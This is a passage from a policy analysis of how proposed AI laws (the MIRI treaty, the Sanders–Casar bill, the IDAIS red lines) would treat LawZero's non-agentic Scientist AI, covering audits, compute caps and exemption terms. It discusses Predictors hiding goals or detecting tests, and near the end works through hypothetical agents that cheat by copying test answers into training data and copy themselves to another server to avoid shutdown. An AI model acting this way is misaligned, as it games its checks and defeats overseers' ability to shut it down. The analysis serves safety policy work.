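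AI Safety Connect's condition that self-improvement wait until it is safe leads to a circular argument. LawZero could argue that the process is safe because the designer has no goals. But some of the evidence for the successor's safety would probably come from the Predictor that helped design it, and a flaw in that Predictor could affect both the design and the evidence. Independent auditors would need a way to check the successor without relying on the Predictor.

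The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard sketched a different kind of rule (quoted in Willison, 2026). The laboratory with the top-ranked model would have to stop using it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else could have access to it. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement, and was making a point about those who do. Under such a rule, the owner of a top-ranked Scientist AI couldn't ask it questions about a successor, though its competitors could. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence itself, no matter who had designed it.

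### Whether advice counts as AI improving AI

Scientist AI would give advice but never change a model directly, and people would decide whether to follow the advice. Under a rule like the one in *A Narrow Path*, the legality of much of Scientist AI's alignment work depends on whether advice that people act on counts as AI improving AI.

The main reason to count it is that the people involved may add very little. Suppose the system proposes 100 changes to its successor's training, in such detail that an engineer only has to type them in. At three minutes each, this takes five hours. The successor is as capable as it would have been if software had made the changes, and it can propose better changes for the system after it. A ban meant to slow this process would have delayed it by less than a day.

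An exemption for advice would also be easy to exploit, because a company could hire people to carry out whatever its AI recommended. AI Safety Connect wants a limit because AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that concern applies whether a person or a program enters the changes.

The main reason not to count a single helpful answer as a violation is that laboratories would then have to stop using AI for nearly all technical work. Engineers ask chatbots about statistics, let AI find bugs in their training code, and use one model to grade another's answers, all of which helps to improve AI. Inspectors would also have to read employees' conversations to enforce the rule.

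People can also slow the process greatly if they do more than type. If the engineer had to understand and test each of the 100 changes and write down why it should work, she might need a day for each, and the work would take about five months instead of five hours. She would probably reject some changes, and she or her managers would have many chances to stop. The Beijing requirement of human assistance makes sense if it means this kind of work.

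Defenders of Scientist AI could add that speed is only one of the dangers. An AI might also plant a back door in its successor or pass on its own aims, and a system without goals would have no motive to do either. This is a good argument for treating Scientist AI more leniently than an agent, but only if inspectors can establish that it has no goals.

A broad reading of the ban would particularly hinder alignment research, since making a model more honest also improves it. An exemption for safety research would help, but companies could stretch it. For example, a coding model that admits its mistakes is also more useful, so its developer could describe the same project as safety research or as product development.

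The case for counting an AI's advice as self-improvement is strongest when the AI designs a successor, because it then makes most of the decisions that determine the new system's capabilities. It is weakest when the AI answers a single question about somebody else's published result. A law could distinguish these cases by who chose the changes and whether anyone on the staff can explain them. Inspectors could check this by picking a few changes at random and questioning the engineers who made them.

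### What an inspector could check

An exemption for non-agentic AI would require someone to verify that a system is non-agentic. IDAIS puts this burden on developers, who should use "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" to show that their systems will not cross the red lines. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds that they must show this to their own country's authorities. Khanna's bill would go further and put independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, as Stan reports.

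These auditors would probably begin with the training code. LawZero's rule against rewarding consequences forbids letting user ratings, sales figures or accuracy measured after release affect the training score, the updates to the network or the choice of version.

A reward for consequences could be less obvious than a sales figure, but an argument from Bengio and colleagues suggests how to detect one. Suppose events A and B are equally likely before either of two equally accurate Predictors is released. Releasing the first Predictor makes A more likely, and releasing the second makes B more likely. If the first gets a higher training score only because it brings about A, the score is rewarding consequences.

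Swapping A and B throughout both Predictors' answers turns the first Predictor into one that brings about B and the second into one that brings about A, so the second now gets the better score. A consequence-invariant score would have rated each Predictor the same before and after the swap, so their ranking could not have changed. An auditor who can run the scoring code could try such swaps, at least in simple artificial cases where the two events are equivalent.

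The auditor must also know that the laboratory ran the code it handed over. One way to check is to save the network regularly during training, then repeat the training between some of the saved versions and compare the results. Suppose there are 10,000 such intervals and the laboratory used a forbidden reward in 100 of them. Repeating 300 random intervals would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing all 100, and would take about 3% of the original run's compute. If the laboratory used the forbidden reward in only one interval, the same check would miss it 97% of the time.

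An honest record of one training run can omit how the laboratory chose that run. The laboratory could have kept the Predictor that its customers liked best, even if the code has no faults. The auditor therefore needs the records of abandoned runs and of the meetings where people compared them. The auditor should also check that training began from random weights, because a network that began as an ordinary language model may have kept goals from its earlier training.

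The dataset is easier to inspect but too large to read in full. An auditor can confirm that it stayed fixed during the run, confirm that it contains no records from after the start date, and check a sample of the labels. If 1,000 randomly chosen "factual" records are all correctly labelled, the true share of mistakes is probably below 0.3%. A dataset with a billion such records could still contain close to three million mistakes.

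Sampling also can't reveal whether somebody chose true records to mislead. A company could include every success of its safety method and leave out the failures, and every record would pass inspection. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody select the data to produce a particular effect, but they leave such attacks out of their analysis. They believe this kind of selection would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident.

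Checking for memory is more straightforward. The Predictor should have no writable memory that persists between queries. An auditor can read the code that runs it, ask the same question before and after thousands of others, and see whether the answer changes. The slow mode draws random values, so the auditor would have to hold those constant. But the scaffold may include a history of earlier queries in the context it sends, which would give the complete system a memory even when the Predictor has none.

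An audit could establish more about the scaffold than about any other part of the system, because the scaffold is ordinary code. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for every choice it makes, and would accept criteria such as calibration on the fixed dataset, results on a fixed set of tests, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. An auditor could see which tools the scaffold can call, whether it has internet access, and whether it can start an experiment or a training run without a person. Those facts may matter more for a law on autonomy than anything inside the Predictor.

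### Why behaviour is weak evidence

If a laboratory won't share its code, inspectors can examine only the system's answers. Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence-invariant training is difficult to test or certify from answers alone. To show a violation, an inspector has to find two futures that were equivalent beforehand but that the Predictor treats differently.

The random-walk example shows when this can work. The Predictor that steers towards position 10 passes a calibration test, but an inspector who knows that left and right are mirror images can add its answers at 5 and −5, which should sum to 1 but sum to 1.5.

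Outside such artificial cases, inspectors will rarely know of a suitable mirror image. A Predictor that steers towards position 0 would pass even this test. A Predictor with a preference might also detect that the test is artificial and answer correctly. A failed test doesn't prove that the Predictor has a goal, because a badly trained network can make lopsided errors without one. Inspectors would have to check whether the errors consistently favoured the same outcome.

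Cohen and colleagues gave a similar reason for banning capable planning agents outright instead of testing them. If a regulator accepts their reasoning, good behaviour in tests can't be enough to exempt Scientist AI either. The Predictor would have to qualify for an exemption because of how LawZero built it.

### The falsification protocol

Bengio and colleagues do propose one experimental check on their central safety claim, which is that dangerous Predictors are rare among those with similar training scores. It has three steps:

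1. Generate many networks with random starting weights and record their training scores.
2. Train many Predictors independently and record which scores they reach.
3. Search within narrow ranges of scores for dangerous Predictors, especially in the ranges where training tends to end up.

If the search finds many dangerous Predictors in one range, the claim is false for that range. A red team that deliberately trained a Predictor to approve harmful actions would probably succeed, but that would show only that dangerous Predictors exist, which nobody disputes. To refute the claim, the team has to show that they are common.

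That requires a fair sample, which is hard to get. Random networks almost never predict well, so the first step will produce practically no examples with the low scores that matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level, with the training score in place of energy. They also mention a training method that adds random noise to every step. The noise keeps the network moving among versions with similar scores instead of settling on one, so researchers can examine many of them.

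Finding no dangerous Predictors proves much less than finding many. If 1,000 independently trained Predictors are all safe, the true share of dangerous ones could still be as high as 0.3%, because a sample that size would contain none about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that at most one in a million is dangerous would take about three million Predictors. Researchers could train that many very small networks, but a very small network probably couldn't carry out a complicated deception, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence about how a large one would behave.

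The count also assumes that researchers can recognise a dangerous Predictor. The paper measures danger by the exact posterior, which nobody can compute, so researchers would have to substitute a simulation or a better-trained Predictor. If the substitute shared the flaw they were looking for, they would count a dangerous Predictor as safe.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments can only refute their claim. Certifying it would need either carefully calibrated sampling or a convincing argument about the structure of the errors needed to cause a particular harm. The limit in the safety theorem depends on two quantities that nobody can calculate directly, so proving the theorem may not be enough to meet the standard that IDAIS sets for developers.

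The theorem's upper limit on the chance of producing a dangerous Predictor also depends on how much added risk people are willing to accept. If a regulator accepts less risk, more Predictors count as dangerous, and the limit may rise. If the developer sets the risk threshold, it can choose a lenient one and report a smaller limit. The regulator should therefore fix the threshold before it sees any results.

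A law that exempted "non-agentic AI" would require inspectors to certify that a system is non-agentic, which they currently have no way to do. They could instead enforce an exemption for systems with a fixed dataset, no lasting memory, no tools, and a person who starts every training run. A Predictor with a hidden goal could still meet all four conditions, but it would have fewer ways to act on that goal.

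## Bans on capability, computing power and types of research

A Predictor that met all four conditions could still be illegal under a law that doesn't mention agents. Some proposals would limit the computing power used in training, the abilities of the finished system, or the subjects that researchers may study. Even proof that the Predictor has no goals would not exempt it from these limits.

### The MIRI agreement

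The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It measures training in floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs:

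- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a laboratory must open its code and data to review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.
- Further training of a finished model, called post-training, is illegal above 10^23. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training.

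Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Computing power is a rough substitute that inspectors can measure in advance. Sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would let people build dangerous models with less computing power. According to the 2026 conference version of Scher and colleagues' paper, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. A cap on training alone would get weaker every year.

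An older, annotated draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft differs from the published version in two ways that matter for Scientist AI.

Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a laboratory could get an exception only if two thirds of an executive council voted for it. In the published version, a technical body grants exceptions for activities that its director considers safe, such as safety evaluations and medical technology. The United States and China, the council's first members, can each veto the council's decisions. An exception can allow training above 10^24 operations.

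The second difference is what counts as restricted research. *Article VIII* of *If Anyone Builds It* covered any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that made the models more capable or AI development more efficient. The published wording, which MIRI's *Summary* repeated in May 2026, covers only training methods for general-purpose systems, and only if the methods would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed. It doesn't restrict research on specific applications, including scientific discovery, as long as that research doesn't advance general abilities.

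### A Predictor trained from scratch

Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualized text retains everything that makes language models capable. If they are right, a Predictor as capable as a leading language model would probably need a similar amount of computing power, which is far above the cap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI notes that by 2025 about 30 models had taken more than 10^25 operations, starting with GPT-4 in 2023. A Predictor on the scale of GPT-4 would therefore need at least ten times the computing power the cap allows, and the largest models have grown since.

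LawZero could train a smaller Predictor legally. A common estimate of the operations needed is

6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. A network with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations, which is just under the cap.

That might be enough for some useful work. In the studies of research forecasting, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters compared AI research ideas about as well as a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. More efficient training methods would also help. If the threefold yearly improvement has continued since August 2025, a training run of 10^24 operations today would produce a model about as capable as one that took 4 × 10^24 operations then, roughly the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

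The cap would be a bigger problem for a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, but the agreement lets people keep running models that predate it. A new, capped Predictor would therefore have to check older agents that had ten or more times as much training.

Limiting the Predictor's size could also weaken the case that it is safe. LawZero expects the Predictor to get closer to the Bayesian posterior with more computing power, and its safety argument relies partly on that. The cap would keep the Predictor at a size where it makes more mistakes, but a smaller Predictor would be less useful to anyone who wanted to do harm with it.

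### A fine-tuned guardrail

The agreement would most likely permit LawZero's first guardrail, which will probably be an existing language model with extra training. By the same formula, a laboratory could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion tokens before it needed approval, and on about 240 billion before it broke the law. For a trillion-parameter model, the thresholds would be about 1.7 billion and 17 billion tokens.

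These limits leave ample room for teaching a model a narrow task. The study that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to judge research ideas used 6,000 pairs of ideas, which would total only 30 million tokens even at 5,000 tokens a pair. Teaching a model to assign calibrated probabilities on every subject might take far more tokens and could need the inspectors' approval.

The agreement would therefore favour the version of Scientist AI with the weaker safety case. It would allow LawZero to fine-tune an existing language model, which may already have goals of its own, but not to train a replacement of the same size from scratch without those goals.

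### Research on the training method

LawZero also needs to develop its methods, and the approved list could be an obstacle. The treaty's definition of frontier methods includes data curation, which covers contextualization, and training algorithms, which cover a consequence-invariant training objective. Both would have to be on the list before LawZero could use them in a run of more than 10^22 operations. Scher and colleagues also intend inspectors to treat any unfamiliar method in a monitored run as evidence of illegal research.

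Experiments below 10^22 operations wouldn't need to use listed techniques, but they could still count as restricted research. Under the older draft they almost certainly would, since LawZero wants to make general-purpose predictions more accurate. Under the published wording, their status would depend on the size of the improvement. Research on contextualization would be legal if it made a model more honest without making it more capable, but if it let a model reach the same accuracy with a tenth of the computing power, that would surely count as a dramatic reduction.

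A ban on capability research would be awkward for LawZero. Bengio and colleagues argue that accuracy and safety come from the same training process, which is one of the attractions of their design. A regulator could conclude from this that research to make the Predictor safer also makes it more capable.

The technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled, meaning that it may continue under monitoring, or prohibited. The treaty forbids its members to fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, so if Canada and Germany joined and the body prohibited LawZero's method, both countries would have to withdraw their support. Controlled status would better suit research whose main purpose is safety, because outsiders could then watch for unexpected gains in capability.

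Work on the scaffold is less likely to be a problem, because the restriction applies to training methods and the scaffold doesn't change the network's parameters. But the treaty's commentary says that the ban would also need to cover better algorithms for running models. That could include the Predictor's slow mode if it made the system much more capable.

### What would happen to research agents

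The MIRI agreement might let alignment researchers keep the agents they already use. It allows people to keep running existing models on monitored chips, and it restricts research by subject, regardless of whether a person or an AI does it. Researchers could keep using an agent built on a 2026 model to test ways to detect deception, but a new Predictor of the same size would be illegal.

Negotiators may drop that permission. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, when they thought it was not obvious that running existing models could advance superintelligence. They wanted to halt progress before AI could automate AI research, and warned that after that point governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them. A treaty signed now would probably need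 to control use too, and researchers could then lose their agents as well.

Scher and colleagues are also sceptical of automating alignment research at all, calling it "an irresponsible gamble". Their main reasons are that early human-level systems may not be clever enough to solve alignment quickly and may be neither aligned nor controllable, while more capable systems are more dangerous to build.

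Scientist AI partly addresses the second reason, because a system with no aims of its own has no motive to sabotage the research, but it doesn't address the first. If judging ideas about superintelligence takes a very capable Predictor, somebody has to build one before anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe. LawZero's assurance that this would be safe depends on quantities that nobody can calculate.

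### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and also impose a temporary pause. Whether the ban would cover Scientist AI depends largely on how the bill defines superintelligence.

In a summary by Sanders and Casar, a system is superintelligent if it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

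Reports on the introduced bill describe a higher threshold. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks to meet the bill's definition. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, also uses the word "exceeds". Neither report mentions easy modification in its account of the definition.

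The difference could decide whether the Predictor is banned. A bare Predictor can't write a program or run a company, so its developer could argue that it doesn't match humans across a broad range of tasks. If the law includes systems that someone can easily modify, a prosecutor could reply that a short program around the Predictor would give it many of those abilities. In the summary, the phrase about modification applies only to the first test. The first test might therefore ban a Predictor that could describe a plan to disempower humanity but had no means to carry it out, while the second test would allow it.

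The pause uses a simpler criterion. Stan reports that it would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the MIRI cap, and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system publicly.

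A guardrail fine-tuned from a frontier model would probably fall under this pause, since the original model's training would presumably count towards the total. LawZero could stay below the limit by starting from a smaller model such as gpt-oss-120B. The two proposals therefore treat the early and late versions of Scientist AI quite differently:

| System | MIRI agreement | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
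| Guardrail fine-tuned from a frontier model | Legal up to 10^23 operations of extra training, with approval above 10^22 | Probably paused |
| Guardrail fine-tuned from gpt-oss-120B | Same as above | Outside the pause |
| Predictor trained from scratch with 7 × 10^23 operations | Legal with approval and listed methods | Outside the pause |
| Predictor trained from scratch with 5 × 10^24 operations | Illegal without an exception | Outside the pause |
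| Predictor trained from scratch with more than 10^25 operations | Illegal without an exception | Paused, then needs a charter, and illegal permanently if it counts as superintelligence |

The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include an AI system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar described a ban on systems with these traits, but Stan reports that the bill's summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

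The Predictor would not modify itself, but it could meet the weapons criterion. In LawZero's own example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the guardrail withholds the Predictor's answer. The department might therefore find no dangerous ability if it tested the whole system, but it would find one if it tested the Predictor alone. Whether the Predictor would meet the deception criterion is less clear, because it could estimate which lie people would believe without telling that lie.

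Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, the bill would remove many research agents along with the systems it targets, and demand for a permitted alternative would be much greater.

LawZero is based in Montreal, so an American law would affect it mainly through its partners, customers and chips. But Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass the Congress of September 2026, which Republicans controlled.

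### The superintelligence statement and Bengio's view

The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, is far shorter than either proposal. Scher and colleagues report that it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. It doesn't mention computing power, and it wouldn't restrict a Predictor unless LawZero tried to make it superintelligent or used it to help build a superintelligent system.

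Bengio signed the statement, and it fits his project. He wants to stop the present race and find a safe way to build very capable AI, and the statement would allow such AI once its conditions were met. LawZero's research could help create the scientific consensus it requires, but other scientists would have to be convinced, and the public would also have to agree.

He has supported restrictions for years. In 2023, he was among more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists who asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The pause would have covered systems more powerful than GPT-4, whether or not they had goals. Since then he has signed the Beijing red lines and co-written the proposal to ban capable long-term planning agents.

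None of these measures permanently limits the size of a system without goals. The pause was temporary, the statement and the Beijing red line on self-improvement are conditional, and the remaining proposal is about agents. Bengio's position is consistent, but he runs LawZero, the organisation that would gain most from an exemption for non-agentic AI, so regulators should get the evidence for such an exemption from people outside it.

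### Turning a Predictor into an agent

The best argument for limiting the capability of a system without goals is that somebody else can supply the goal. It takes a short program:

1. A person writes down a goal, G, and describes the current situation, x.
2. A generator, such as the Explainer or an ordinary language model, proposes possible actions.
3. For each action a, the program asks the Predictor for Q(G | x, do(a)), the probability of reaching the goal if someone takes that action.
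4. The program carries out the action with the highest probability.
5. It adds the result to x and returns to step 2.

Suppose the goal is for a model to score above 90% on a test by Friday. The Predictor gives a 30% chance of success if the program adjusts the training settings, 45% if it adds more data, and 95% if it copies the test answers into the training data. All three estimates may be accurate. The program then cheats by copying the answers, although neither the Predictor nor the person who wrote the goal intended that.

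The same arithmetic can produce self-preservation. Suppose the program has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its overall chance is 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%. If copying itself to a second server would cut the risk of a shutdown to 1%, its overall chance would rise to 0.99 × 0.90 = 89%. The program picks whatever makes success most likely, so it makes the copy, even though nobody trained the Predictor to avoid being switched off.

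This version is potentially more dangerous than a program that bases its choice on what a human agent would do next, because an action that no person would consider can still get the highest score.

Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor inside an agentic system. Their design puts any agency in the scaffold, where people can read the code and a guardrail can check each action. That protects a laboratory from accidents, but anyone who has the Predictor's weights (the numbers that define the trained network) can write a different scaffold without the guardrail.

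A converted Predictor might not make a very good agent. If it scored 1,000 actions at each of 100 steps, it would need 100,000 answers, or 5 million if it used the slow mode with 50 draws for each. A model trained to act would usually produce the next action directly. The Predictor's estimates might also be poor for actions that nobody had tried, and the loop could only choose among the actions that its generator proposed. But computing gets cheaper, and someone could use the Predictor's choices as training examples for a faster agent.

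### Capability limits or an exemption

The risk that someone will turn a Predictor into an agent depends on what other agents are available. As long as anyone can rent a capable agent from an AI company, few people would bother to build a slower one from a Predictor. If a ban removed those agents, a powerful Predictor could become the easiest way to build an illegal one. The more successful the ban, the more reason a government would have to limit the Predictor or guard it closely.

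Inspectors can also check a cap on computing power before training starts, whereas they have no reliable way to confirm that a finished network has no goals. The cap protects against thieves and careless owners too, because it prevents models that would exceed it from being trained.

But a cap applies the same limit to very different systems. It would stop LawZero from training a large Predictor, even one that never left a guarded building, while leaving older agents of the same size in use. A fixed cap would also stop working as training methods improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 operations three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research more tightly.

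Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, takes a position between the two in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants society to build tools that lack at least one of these. A Predictor would be general and intelligent but have little autonomy, so it is close to what he favours. He nonetheless proposes a hard limit of 10^27 operations for training any AI, including tools. That is a thousand times MIRI's cap and would leave LawZero ample computing power to train a Predictor.

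Aguirre's combination makes sense for Scientist AI. A high limit would apply to everyone, and below it a system without autonomy would face lighter rules than an agent. The weakness is that autonomy is the easiest of the three qualities to add afterwards. An exemption for the Predictor alone would still apply after someone had put the Predictor in a loop, so the exemption should cover a complete system, including the scaffold, where it runs and who may use it.

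### What an exemption would have to specify

The first term covers what the system may output. It seems reasonable to start by allowing probabilities for factual statements but not next-word probabilities, which would let users rebuild a language model. Banning every question about which action would work best would go too far, because it would rule out ranking experiments, one of the main things that alignment researchers want from Scientist AI. The law could allow rankings of actions that people will carry out themselves.

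Limits on the number of questions would help enforce this. A researcher might ask 200 questions a day, while the loop described above could need 100,000 for a single task. A guardrail is harder to tell apart from a loop, because checking 2,000 actions a day for ten harms, with two probabilities for each harm, would take 40,000 answers. It should have a separate permit, under which the agent learns only whether an action may go ahead. An agent that saw the probabilities could use them to search for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimated.

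The second term covers who holds the weights. Publishing them would make every other condition unenforceable. A single theft could do the same, because a thief could run the model on a cluster of up to 16 H100s, which the MIRI agreement leaves unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a Predictor with a trillion parameters would take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

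The exemption should require the holder to keep the weights in a secure, inspected facility and give outside users access only through an interface that records their questions. These conditions could conflict with LawZero's hope of working with companies such as Cohere to build its methods into their models. A company could run its own copy only if it met the same conditions, and each additional copy would need protection. Alignment researchers sometimes need access to a network's internal workings, and for that they would have to work inside the facility.

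The third term specifies which scaffolds the holder may use. Three kinds look safe enough to permit: one that answers a question and stops, one that blocks or allows another system's action, and one that ranks a list for a person. The exemption should exclude any scaffold that carries out its own highest-ranked action, writes and runs code, or starts a training run. Running measurements from a short approved list in a sealed environment could be an exception, but the holder should have to apply for it separately.

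Any change to the scaffold would need a fresh review, since a few lines of code can turn an adviser into an agent, but reviewing every minor correction would be slow. The MIRI agreement's rules on training offer a useful model, in which the technical body approves a set of small modifications in advance and the laboratory reports each one it makes.

Under the MIRI agreement, such terms could be conditions of an exception, provided neither the United States nor China vetoed it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, they could go into a charter, though no charter could permit a system that met the definition of superintelligence. Either authority could also start small by approving a Predictor of 10^24 operations and having independent teams test its calibration and search for dangerous versions. If the results were good, the authority could then consider a Predictor ten times larger, but it could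 refuse it if the teams found that dangerous Predictors were common.
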